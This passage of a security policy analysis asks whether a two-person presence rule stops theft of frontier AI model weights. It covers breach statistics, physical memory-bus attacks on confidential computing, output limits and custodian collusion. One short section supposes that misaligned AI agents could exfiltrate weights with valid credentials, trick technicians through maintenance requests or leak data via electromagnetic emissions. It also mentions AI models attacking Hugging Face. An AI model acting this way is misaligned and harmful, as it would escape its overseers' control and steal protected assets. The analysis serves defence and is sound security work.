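Larger collections of breaches are a better guide to what attackers usually do. The best known is the annual report by the US telecommunications company Verizon. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025.

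In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). This made flaws the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Stolen or misused credentials accounted for 13% (eSecurity Planet, *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

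The 13% covers only the first step of a breach. Passwork, which sells password software and so has an interest in the subject, points out that Verizon also found attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. A third party, such as a supplier, was involved in 48%. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total for remote attacks.

Mandiant's figures for 2025 are similar. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 32% of intrusions and by phishing over the phone in 11%. SecurityWeek reports that another 10% built on an earlier compromise and 9% began with stolen credentials. All these percentages exclude intrusions where investigators couldn't identify how the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

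Mandiant also reports on North Korean IT workers, who typically use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. They are a real example of RAND's planted candidates. These cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all the intrusions Mandiant investigated. A presence rule would not constrain someone who never comes to the building, but identity checks during hiring and limits on remote access might.

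None of these numbers is the probability that someone will steal a frontier model. Most of the victims had nothing comparable to protect, and many attackers wanted money quickly. An intelligence service that wanted one particular set of weights would spend more time on the target and might combine a recruited technician with a remote attack. The statistics do support the more modest conclusion that a developer with unpatched software or weak logins has a common problem, which a second person in the server room won't fix.

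### How AI changes the balance

AI models are making software flaws easier to find and exploit. Verizon reports that attackers using AI have cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. It also advises security teams to prepare for a surge of patches, because AI is finding flaws at an accelerating rate. Its data end in October 2025, so they predate the most capable models of 2026.

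Kutscher judged that AI was not yet directly causing breaches in 2025, and that most still came from basic human and organizational failures. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows how quickly this can change.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. A frontier developer is unusually well placed to do this because it can try its newest models on its own code before outsiders have access to them. But someone still has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Security Point Break reports that organizations patched more in 2025 and still fell behind. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also describes faster exploitation and slower repairs.

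For now, attackers' use of AI probably makes the two-person rule less valuable relative to other measures. A model can search code for flaws or write a convincing message to a help desk, but it can't pull a drive out of a rack without someone's help. Better AI therefore helps attackers more with remote routes than with physical ones. This gives a developer with a limited security budget more reason to spend it on defending the remote routes.

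If AI helps developers remove most of the flaws in their software, or if developers isolate the weights from outside networks, a determined thief would have fewer ways to steal them remotely. Bribing a technician would then be more attractive than it is today.

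## What one person alone with the hardware could take or plant

The best argument for a two-person presence rule is that some thefts require someone in the room. A technician alone with the servers could take a storage device, install a part that gives someone access later, or read secrets from a machine while it runs. RAND judged that, in most cases, an attacker with physical access to a system can gain meaningful access to the information on it. Encryption makes all three attacks harder but doesn't rule any of them out.

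### Carrying out a drive

A server that runs a model may keep a complete copy of the weights on a local drive so that it can restart quickly. Pulling out that drive takes seconds and needs no password. Larger storage systems usually spread each file across many drives, so a thief who takes one drive gets only fragments. A technician who maintains the machines probably knows which drives hold a complete copy.

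Copying the weights onto a device brought in from outside is harder. At one gigabyte per second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy, and the server has to accept the device and let the person read the weights. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, staff remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. This makes such copying difficult, but someone could still take a drive that is already in the machine.

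A stolen drive is of little use to a thief who can't decrypt it. RAND asks developers to encrypt stored weights at every security level and, from SL2 up, to secure the keys in a key management system. If a developer does this for every copy, requiring a second person adds little protection against a thief who takes only the drive.

The two-person rule matters more if the encryption has a gap. The security team can't encrypt files it doesn't know about, which may include checkpoints (saved versions of a model) left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher made and forgot. A thief can also keep an encrypted drive and look for the key later, perhaps through one of the remote routes. The developer can change the key on its own copies but not on the stolen one.

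Staff also have legitimate reasons to carry drives out. Hardware in AI data centres fails daily, as Guo and Tomlinson noted, and a failed drive may still contain readable data. RAND cites several companies that disposed of drives without properly destroying the data. The developer therefore has to control both who removes a drive from the rack and what happens to it afterwards.

One of RAND's SL3 options lets engineers run any code they like on the weights, provided the computers are on an isolated network and no storage device can enter or leave the room. RAND suggests limiting this access to 50 people. These engineers can already access the decrypted weights, so preventing theft depends on the search at the door and the other people in the room. RAND warns that it may become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying digital technology.

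### Leaving something behind

RAND concludes that encryption alone can't stop someone with physical access, because the attacker can wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. The attacker can plant a device that records the user's password as it is typed, or software that copies the data when the user next opens them. One visit may be enough, and the theft can happen weeks after the attacker has left.

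RAND cites two cases. In London, people posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, a mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or an engineer's computer. Neither target was an AI data centre, and the Stuxnet account comes from press reporting. But both cases show how useful it is to have an apparent reason to be there. That reason need not involve the protected system, since a cleaner may have access to the same room.

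A planted transmitter could also get around an output limit, which covers only the connections the developer knows about. At ten megabits per second, it would take just over nine days to send a terabyte. The shielding around the Red Zones that Thiergart and colleagues propose should block radio signals, but in an ordinary data centre somebody has to find the device. If staff sweep for devices monthly, as RAND suggests at SL3, one planted the day after a sweep could operate for about a month. A companion might stop the person before the device is in place.

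### Reading a machine while it runs

A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can process it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that this makes a chip's computing cores attractive targets for physical attack.

Confidential computing reduces what one person alone with the hardware could take or plant. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, using keys that the machine's administrator never holds. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report that lets a remote computer check the machine's hardware and software. A developer can then release the key to the weights only to machines that pass the check.

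Nvidia extends this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights on the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would greatly improve weight security if developers implemented it correctly.

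However, these systems assume that nobody physically attacks the running machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's version treats the software that manages the machine as hostile and doesn't rely on the honesty of technicians who handle switched-off hardware. But it does trust whoever hosts the machine not to carry out invasive attacks while it runs. Nvidia's GPU protections inherit the assumptions of the Intel and AMD systems they work with, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

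RAND's SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing that withstands physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not yet offer this, and Thiergart and colleagues still listed the gap in March 2026, so a developer can't close it by buying current confidential computing technology.

#### What researchers broke in 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that this gap is practical and cheap to exploit. Each used a small device placed between a processor and its memory.

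Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost about $50. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it exposed protected data in readable form on Intel systems and let the researchers insert backdoors into protected virtual machines on AMD systems. It also bypassed a defence AMD had recently added against BadRAM, a similar earlier attack.

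WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke Intel's SGX protection on servers with an older type of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices in these two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

The WireTap researchers then attacked servers with newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers extracted the secret keys behind Intel's attestations from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, and passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads with no protection.

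That last result is especially relevant to model weights. If a developer's systems send the decryption key to any machine that passes the attestation check, a thief who can forge an attestation might receive the key on an unprotected machine. The presence rule might not prevent this, because the thief could extract the secrets needed for the forgery from a server they bought. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement that accepts only listed processors in physically secure places. The thief would then have to tamper with a listed machine in a guarded room, where the presence rule applies.

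#### The manufacturers' replies

Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by saying that their products' protections don't cover physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that software and firmware updates can't fix the problem. Intel said a memory encryption feature on some of its processors can add protection, and urged customers to keep their machines physically secure.

Intel and AMD did not change their position after TEE.fail. Intel again placed such attacks out of scope in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processors encrypt memory, which gives the same result each time identical data is written to the same address. Fixing this requires a change to the processor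 hardware.

For now, protection against these attacks depends largely on whoever controls the building, which is probably the strongest technical argument for a presence rule. A developer that adopts confidential computing to protect weights from its own administrators still needs to stop a technician from tampering with the machine.

#### Limits of the attacks

The attacks are less alarming for a well-run data centre than for a server hosted by a stranger. *TEE Anchor* notes that someone has to install the device on the machine, so tightly guarded data centres are more resistant. None of the three teams reported reading a frontier model's weights out of GPU memory. Their main targets were the central processor's memory and the keys that passed through it.

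The attackers needed privileged access to the system as well as physical access. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system on the Intel machines they attacked. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits researchers behind Battering RAM, also describes an attacker with both privileged access and access to the motherboard. A technician who can open a server but not log in as an administrator would probably need help from an administrator.

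Confidential computing can also fail without anyone in the room for guards or companions to see. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses software alone to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips, which lets the attacker forge attestations.

Hardware that resists tampering could eventually weaken the case for the two-person rule, because a technician alone with the machine would have much less to gain. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes a sealed module that would store the weights and run the model without ever outputting the weights, inside an enclosure designed to resist physical attack. RAND knew of no existing version in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues propose tamper protection for AI chips that could erase sensitive data when it detects an attack, but warn that such features take years to develop.

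### Why output limits make the room matter more

An output limit slows down theft over the network, even if the attacker has already broken into the machine. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts code and data through one connection and returns results through another at no more than 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, one terabyte takes 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. (RAND equates the limit with about 100 bits per second, but it works out at nearly 900.)

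Researchers may need more than that, so RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte per month and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 50 gigabytes per month and would need 20 months to take out one terabyte.

A thief might not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that four bits per weight are enough for a useful copy, which would shrink a one-terabyte file of 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of specialized parts, called experts, only some of which are active at a time, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. That would reduce the 250 gigabytes to about 63. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the original file's size, and preferably less.

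The table applies RAND's example limits to a one-terabyte model. It assumes that the thief fills the entire allowance with stolen data and that nobody intervenes.

| Limit or route | Time for 1 TB | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB per hour (SL3) | About 285 years | About 29 years |
| 1% of the weights' size per year (SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the weights' size per year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
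| 50 researchers at 1 GB per month each (SL3) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 50 GB per month from an isolated network (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| One drive, carried out | One trip | One trip |

Fifty researchers with a quota of one gigabyte each can remove 60% of a terabyte in a year, far more than the 1% RAND suggests elsewhere in the same SL3 option. A developer that copies the quota without checking it against the size of its model could set a weak limit. The SL5 figure also looks loose, but SL5 requires several people to review and approve anything leaving the isolated network, and the SL4 limit on network connections still applies.

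RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group only if the developer applies the limits to every connection and bases them on the useful size of the weights.

A carried drive can still get past all of these limits. The SL3 and SL4 limits apply only to server outputs and network connections. RAND's SL5 limit does cover drives and documents, but enforcing it depends on someone finding a drive that a thief hasn't declared. Someone who carries a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, roughly 15 million times faster than 400 kilobytes per hour. Cutting the annual network limit from 5% to 1% extends a full theft over the network from 20 years to 100, but it doesn't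 slow a theft by drive.

Tighter limits therefore make the physical route relatively more attractive, just as isolating the weights from outside networks does. They don't make that route any easier, so a developer with weak limits should still tighten them.

Output limits can also mean that staff carry more drives out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the enclaves that hold the weights at different sites unconnected, and require staff to move anything above the output limit on encrypted physical media. As a speculative example, they suggest synchronizing a model's training between sites this way once a day. A guard who sees a drive leaving would then have to know whether that drive was supposed to leave.

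RAND's SL5 benchmark reduces this problem by allowing media out of the isolated network only if each piece can hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A thief would need 100 pieces to take the whole file, or ten to take a useful tenth. This limit helps guards spot unusual quantities of approved media, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking a full-size drive from a server.

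### What a companion can see

A second person can see a technician pull out a drive, open a server or plug in a device, but can't see what is inside the parts. Whether these actions look suspicious depends on what the second person expects the job to involve. Removing a drive is clearly wrong if the job is to replace a fan. But if the job is to replace a drive, the second person can't tell whether the technician is removing the right one if they have only the technician's word for it.

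The memory attacks of 2025 would probably be fairly easy to spot during installation, because they require work inside the server. The TEE.fail equipment also included a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals and would look out of place during a routine repair. A device already installed would be harder to notice, especially if the companion had no reason to open the machine.

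Swapped parts are harder for a second person to catch. Someone watching a technician replace a cable may see nothing unusual, because a cable with a hidden chip can look like any other. Checking serial numbers and using only parts the developer supplies would help, provided nobody had tampered with the parts before they arrived.

A component altered before delivery needs other checks. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing for critical hardware. They warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism, so a developer has to address that risk before the chip reaches the room.

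A companion is also more useful against visible acts that trigger no alert. A server can usually report a missing drive within moments, although staff may mistake the alert for another hardware failure. A swapped cable may not trigger an alert, and the companion could then be the only person with a chance to notice it before the next inspection.

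## Which attackers a second person stops

The protection a two-person presence rule provides depends on who is attacking and on what the second person is able and willing to do about it. The attacker might be a bored technician, a contractor working for a foreign state or the company's own chief executive. A second person who would challenge the technician might defer to the chief executive.

### Deterring, preventing and reporting

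A second person can discourage a theft, stop it while it is happening or report it afterwards.

Deterrence works if the attacker expects to be caught. At SL3, RAND suggests telling employees that the developer monitors their interactions with the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive systems. A companion can deter in the same way, even if they are not very attentive, as long as the attacker doesn't know that. Deterrence doesn't work on someone who plans to be abroad before anyone finds out, or who doesn't realize they are helping a thief. For example, RAND points out that a recruiter can disguise a bribe as payment for trying out a new product.

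To prevent a theft, the companion has to recognize it in time and then object, get in the way or call a guard. A thief can pull out a drive in seconds but needs minutes to leave a guarded building, so a quick alarm may be enough.

A report the next morning may still prevent the theft if a technician has planted a device that needs weeks to collect a password. But if a readable copy of the weights has already left the building, a later report helps the police without bringing the copy back.

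To prevent or report a theft, the companion must understand the work, watch it and be independent of the other person. Independence is probably the hardest to arrange, because a junior employee may not want to challenge the manager who decides their pay, and old friends may cover for each other.

### How often people notice and speak up

RAND supports its advice on reporting with a finding that in 32 of 83 exfiltration cases (39%), someone noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. The finding comes from *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which used public records to study people convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense. Someone reported the behaviour in 23 of the 32 cases, and the researchers found no evidence of a report in the other nine.

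The 39% figure does not measure how often a companion would catch a thief, because the observer could be anyone and may have noticed something other than the theft. The study also includes only people the authorities caught, and a report makes an arrest more likely, so both figures may be too high for thieves in general. They could also be too low, because public records are incomplete and probably miss some warnings.

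Twenty-one of the 83 thieves told someone other than an accomplice or a handler (the person who runs a spy) about their thefts, and nine of them told a colleague. A custodian who spends long shifts with the same people may hear such a remark, but only if the thief has been stealing for a while. Of the 79 people whose activity the researchers could date, 47 had been taking material for more than two years before their arrest, and 11 for more than ten. That may give a document thief's colleagues years to become suspicious, but stealing weights may take only one trip.

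The study also shows that insiders carry material out of secure buildings. In 24 of the 45 cases where the method was known, the thief walked out with the material hidden in a bag or under clothing. The study also cites Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking government data over two decades, on paper and in digital form. The alleged total was 50 terabytes, 25 times the size of a two-terabyte weight file.

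In response, Jaros and colleagues recommended random searches and fewer places where people can copy sensitive material, rather than a two-person rule. A search at the exit can catch a stolen drive even if both people in the room are thieves, but it won't find a device that someone has left in a server. A developer that can afford only searches or a two-person rule should probably start with searches if its main worry is stolen drives.

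### Insiders and visitors acting alone

A curious employee who wants to look around or try something unauthorized is the easiest attacker to stop. Such an employee has little to gain and could lose their job, so a second person's presence is usually enough to deter them.

A disgruntled employee has a stronger motive. In 20 of the 83 defence cases, a setback at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision to take material. Other records suggest that disgruntled insiders more often want to cause damage. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which summarizes a collection of US cases kept at Carnegie Mellon University, lists 51 insiders (4.6%) who showed signs of disgruntlement, 34 of whom committed sabotage. An attentive companion can stop an employee from pulling out a drive and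 may be able to stop them from smashing it. The employee could still do harm from a laptop, so managers should review all of a person's access after a dismissal or demotion.

A maintenance contractor has a legitimate reason to open the machines and often understands them better than the escort does. The contractor may also secretly work for an attacker. RAND cites a press report that the people behind Stuxnet set up several front companies to get their mechanic into Iran's Natanz site. An escort can stop a contractor from leaving with a drive but, as with a swapped cable, may miss an altered part. An escort who has done the same repair before is more likely to notice it.

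Guards, badge readers and vestibules are the main defense against an impostor getting through the door, such as RAND's example of someone who claims to have just been inside and forgotten something. Under a two-person rule, the impostor also needs an accomplice or a real employee as an escort. The escort should confirm the visit with whoever requested it, using a phone number that did not come from the visitor. An escort who doesn't may accompany the impostor to the rack and help find the right server.

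The rule is most useful against one bribed or threatened custodian. Vetting may have missed this person, who has a valid badge and is familiar to the guards, so the second person may be the only obstacle left. Bribery is probably more common than threats. Jaros and colleagues found a motive for 79 of the 83 thieves they studied, and money was a motive for 40 of them and blackmail for only five. Recruiters can also combine the two methods. RAND describes some who ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee who did it.

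A bribed custodian is less useful to the recruiter when accompanied by an honest one. A threatened custodian has the truthful excuse that nobody is ever alone with the machines, although a determined recruiter could respond by threatening both custodians. This protection ends if the custodian can also export the weights from a terminal without anyone else's approval, because the recruiter will ask for that instead.

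### Two custodians working together

A two-person rule does not stop two custodians who conspire to steal the weights. They only have to wait until they share a shift, unless the developer also adopts RAND's SL4 check on pairs.

The rule's value against corrupt custodians therefore depends on how often a developer has two of them at once. Nobody has published that figure for AI developers, so the calculation below is illustrative.

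Suppose a developer has 20 custodians, and each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that none is compromised is 81.8% (0.99²⁰), so the chance that at least one is compromised is 18.2%. The chance of exactly one is 16.5% (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹), which leaves a 1.7% chance of at least two.

The rule raises the number of compromised custodians a thief needs from one to two. If each of 20 custodians independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, having at least two compromised is about eleven times less likely than having at least one. The chance that both members of a particular pair are compromised is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than the chance for one person. The overall reduction is smaller because the thief can use any of the 190 pairs that 20 people can form.

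The two compromised custodians must also be on duty together. If exactly two are compromised and the developer picks one pair at random for each shift, they will work together in one shift in 190 on average. If they can wait a year, with one shift on each of about 250 working days, the chance that they share at least one shift is 1 − (189/190)²⁵⁰, or about 73%.

If the developer instead splits the 20 custodians at random into ten permanent pairs, the two compromised people have a one in 19 chance (about 5%) of being partners, and otherwise they never share a shift. However, permanent partners get to know each other well, so one may find it easier to recruit the other. That is a reason to follow NIST's advice to consider rotation. A developer that rotates its custodians can make collusion harder to plan by announcing each pair only when the shift begins.

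### Why compromised custodians may come in pairs

The calculation assumes that each custodian is corrupted independently of the others. That is unlikely, because recruiters often work through personal ties. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990. About 40% of them were recruits rather than volunteers, and family or friends had recruited 40% of those, or roughly one in six of the whole group. Custodians who have worked together for years may be friends, and some may be related or share a previous employer.

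Of the insiders in the Carnegie Mellon collection, 128 (11.5%) colluded with at least one other insider, and 238 (21.3%) colluded with an outsider. Both figures include 67 people who did both. The Software Engineering Institute lists collusion as unknown for 123 insiders. Of the rest, 87% had no accomplice inside the organization. This favours the two-person rule, since most of these people would have had to find an accomplice or get past an honest colleague.

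But most of them probably worked in places where one person could commit the crime alone, so they didn't need a partner. A two-person rule gives a thief a reason to look for one. The figures also come mainly from federal criminal cases of fraud, sabotage, intellectual property theft and misuse, and spies seeking model weights may behave differently.

A shared grievance can also make several custodians open to the same recruitment pitch, for example if the company cuts their pay or signs a contract that many of them consider immoral. RAND warns that recruiters adapt their cover story to the target's beliefs. If a team worries about dangerous AI, a story about slowing it down could appeal to more than one member.

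The table shows how these factors change the illustrative result. The gain is the chance that at least one custodian is compromised, divided by the chance that at least two are.

| Assumption | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | Gain from requiring two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 custodians, 1% each, independent | 9.6% | 0.4% | About 22 times |
| 20 custodians, 1% each, independent | 18.2% | 1.7% | About 11 times |
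| 50 custodians, 1% each, independent | 39.5% | 8.9% | About 4 times |
| 20 custodians, and a lone compromised one recruits a colleague 11.5% of the time | 18.2% | 3.6% | About 5 times |
| 20 custodians with an occasional shared grievance | 13.9% | 3.5% | About 4 times |

The 11.5% in the fourth row comes from the Carnegie Mellon collection, and the developer's true figure could be much higher or lower. The last row uses an assumed 5% chance each year of a grievance that raises every custodian's risk to 10%. The risk in other years is about 0.5%, so the average is still 1%, but the gain falls from about elevenfold to about fourfold.

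The first three rows show that a compromised pair becomes more likely as the number of custodians grows. Going from 20 custodians to 50 makes such a pair about five times as likely, even if the new people are just as trustworthy. A developer that adds custodians to staff a two-person rule may therefore lose some of the protection the rule was meant to provide. Cutting the number to ten would make a compromised pair about a quarter as likely as with 20, but would leave fewer people to cover the shifts.

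### A state with several people inside

A foreign intelligence service can target people who work together, or train candidates and send them to apply for jobs, so it doesn't have to rely on two custodians becoming disloyal by chance. RAND notes that one trained candidate can apply to many companies, because employers tend to look for similar qualities.

Known cases suggest that attackers place agents in jobs less often than they recruit existing staff. Jaros and colleagues found evidence that only nine of the 83 thieves they studied had sought a job in order to take material. That count leaves out agents who were never caught, and well-trained agents may be harder to catch. Still, a developer that screens only new employees would miss people who change after they are hired.

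If a state controls three of the 20 custodians, three of the 190 possible pairs consist entirely of people it controls. With random pairing, one of those pairs comes up about once in 63 shifts, and the chance of at least one such shift in 250 is about 98%. If the state also recruited the person who draws up the schedule, it could have two of its custodians paired without waiting for a random pairing.

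The rule still makes the operation riskier for the state, because each extra person it approaches might report the attempt. If each approach had a 20% chance of being reported (another illustrative number), two approaches would have a 36% chance of producing at least one report. A two-person rule probably won't stop a patient state, but it delays the operation and gives the developer more chances to discover it. RAND recommends training staff to recognize recruiters and know whom to tell, which should make them more likely to report an approach.

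### Armed groups and senior executives

A second technician can't fight off an armed group. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data facility, the fourth there in two years, in which attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A second technician gives such attackers one more person to hurt or threaten. The rule can help with detection, because the second person might press an alarm while the attackers deal with the first, but stopping the attack takes strong doors, armed guards and a quick police response.

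A second person may not stop a senior executive, because that person may work for the executive. Under RAND's SL5 rule, a chief executive who wanted to enter alone would have to break the rule openly. But the executive can bring an obedient assistant or order two custodians to copy the weights. Both custodians may believe the order is legitimate, and sometimes it will be. RAND's list of threats includes an organization's leaders selling access to sensitive material, often in secret.

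A companion can stop an executive only if the company has given that companion the right to refuse. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the security team could overrule the company's leaders on security matters, and staff would have clear instructions on whom to contact outside the company about suspected illegitimate access, for example the FBI if a senior official is involved. These protections let a custodian tell an executive to wait while someone the executive doesn't control checks the request. Otherwise, the most likely good outcome is a report after the access has happened.

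### Attackers who never enter the room

The presence rule affects a criminal or state hacker working remotely only if the attack needs help from someone in the room. Attacks on an isolated network can need such help. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service, hoping that staff in a hurry to restore it will connect a debugging device to a system that should stay offline. A second person who knows the procedure could refuse. But two people under the same pressure may both make an exception, which is why RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids breaking security rules even during an outage.

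The presence rule doesn't stop an AI agent with valid credentials either. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insiders but include no measures specifically for them yet, because defences against states largely work against them too. The presence rule is an exception, since it can stop a human spy at the rack but not an agent with permission to move files.

An agent that can create maintenance requests could also use honest people. It could ask for a drive to go to the wrong site, and two technicians might carry out the request together without suspecting anything. Custodians should confirm unusual requests with a person who knows why the work is necessary. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced model could send out information by varying a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Nobody standing nearby would see that, so they propose shielded racks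 for the machines that process the most sensitive models.

### Verdict for each attacker

The verdicts below assume that the companion understands the work, watches it and, where the attacker's position allows, is independent of the attacker. "Stopped" means the attempt in the room probably fails, though the attacker may still have a route over the network. "Detected" means someone probably finds out, but perhaps too late.

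| Attacker | Effect of the presence rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curious or disgruntled employee | Stopped | The companion deters the attempt or raises the alarm |
| Maintenance contractor taking a drive | Stopped | The escort can see the drive leave the machine |
| Maintenance contractor fitting an altered part | Unaffected | The part can look normal, even to a careful escort |
| Impostor | Stopped | The escort confirms the visit before opening the door |
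| One bribed or threatened custodian | Stopped | The custodian is never alone with the equipment |
| Two colluding custodians | Delayed | They wait until they share a shift |
| State with several placed or recruited staff | Delayed | It needs more people and a shift that puts two of them together |
| Armed group | Detected | The second person may trigger an alarm but can't resist |
| Senior executive | Detected | The companion can report the act but may lack the power to refuse |
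| Remote criminal or state hacker | Unaffected | The attack happens over the network |
| AI agent with valid credentials | Unaffected | The agent acts through software and doesn't need to enter |

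## Where the copies are and who controls the buildings

All these conclusions assume that the second person is in the room where the weights are, but the weights of a model in commercial use are in many rooms. The developer trains the model on one group of machines, studies it on others and may run it for customers on thousands more, and all these machines need the weights. Other companies own many of the buildings where the machines are kept.

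### The copies of one model

During training, software spreads the weights across the memory of many chips and regularly saves checkpoints so that training can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. One from the last days of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Developers can delete old checkpoints, but researchers often want to keep some to study how the model changed or to restart from an earlier point.

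Researchers then copy the weights to other clusters to test the model and retrain it for particular uses. Each retrained version is another set of weights worth stealing. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists several kinds of model besides the company's main commercial ones, including older models still on sale, versions that Anthropic or its customers have fine-tuned, a version for national security agencies called Claude Gov, and models that only Anthropic staff use. A presence rule written for one named model would not cover the other models related to it.

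Most copies are probably on inference servers, the machines that run the model for customers. Each server, or small group of servers working together, must hold the whole model in memory. If a one-terabyte model fits on one server and the developer runs 2,000 such servers, there are 2,000 complete copies in memory and perhaps another 2,000 on local drives.

These servers may be in many places. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its best public model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) still names platforms run by all three. Cloud companies usually run a popular service in several regions so that it responds quickly and survives a local failure, though we can't tell from a list of platforms how many buildings hold the weights.

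The developer also needs an off-site backup in case of fire, and key systems to unlock the encrypted copies. The key systems have their own backups.

| What is there | Likely location | Are the weights readable there? | Does a rule for the archive alone cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master copy | Archive | Only with the key | Yes |
| Training checkpoints | Storage near the training cluster | Yes, when training loads them | Only if the archive is in the same room |
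| Research copies | Research clusters | Yes, during experiments | No |
| Inference copies | Data centres in several regions | Yes, almost all the time | No |
| Backup | A separate site | Only with the key | No |
| Keys | Key systems at one or more sites | No, but the keys unlock copies elsewhere | No |

The archive is an odd place to start using a two-person rule, because it holds one copy out of perhaps thousands, staff seldom need to visit it, and encryption already protects it well. The running copies are readable, and technicians often visit the machines that hold them to replace parts.

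### Which rooms to include

A developer could apply the rule at every site that holds a copy. This closes the most gaps, but keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping a pair of custodians available at all times takes about ten per site, so 20 sites would need about 200.

The table below extends the earlier illustrative calculation, in which each custodian independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. It assumes that each site has ten custodians who work only there.

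| Sites | Custodians | At least one compromised anywhere | Two compromised at the same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 30 | 26.0% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 200 | 86.6% | 8.2% |

Every site holds the same weights, so a thief needs only one of them. At 20 sites, the two-person rule cuts the chance that the thief has enough insiders from 86.6% to 8.2%. On these assumptions, going from 20 sites to one would help about as much as the rule does, because the chance is 9.6% at a single site where ten people may each work alone.

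That favours concentrating the copies. In 2024, RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. But a developer with millions of users may need more chips and electricity than a few sites can supply. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* predicts that energy supply, permits and other constraints will push many AI data centres outside the West, where it says they would be especially vulnerable. A developer might still keep its newest model at a few well-guarded sites for some months and spread only older ones more widely. Thieves could then steal the older models more easily, and the few sites would become more attractive targets.

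The cheapest option is to apply the two-person rule only to the systems that hold the encryption keys. These systems take up little space and need few visits, so the rule disrupts almost nothing. It helps protect the archive, the backup and any encrypted drive that someone steals or throws away.

A two-person rule for the key room protects running copies much less than stored ones. If a server in another country restarts at night, the developer won't want to wake two custodians before it can serve customers again, so the key system will normally release the key automatically to any machine that passes the attestation check. Someone who tampers with that machine never has to enter the key room. Still, a developer that can guard only one room should probably choose the key room over the archive, because one key may unlock many copies.

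### Buildings that someone else runs

Developers rent mainly from two kinds of company. A colocation company provides the building, power and cooling, and the customer brings its own servers, often in a locked cage. A cloud company also owns the servers, and its technicians repair them. A cloud customer may not know which rack its work is running on.

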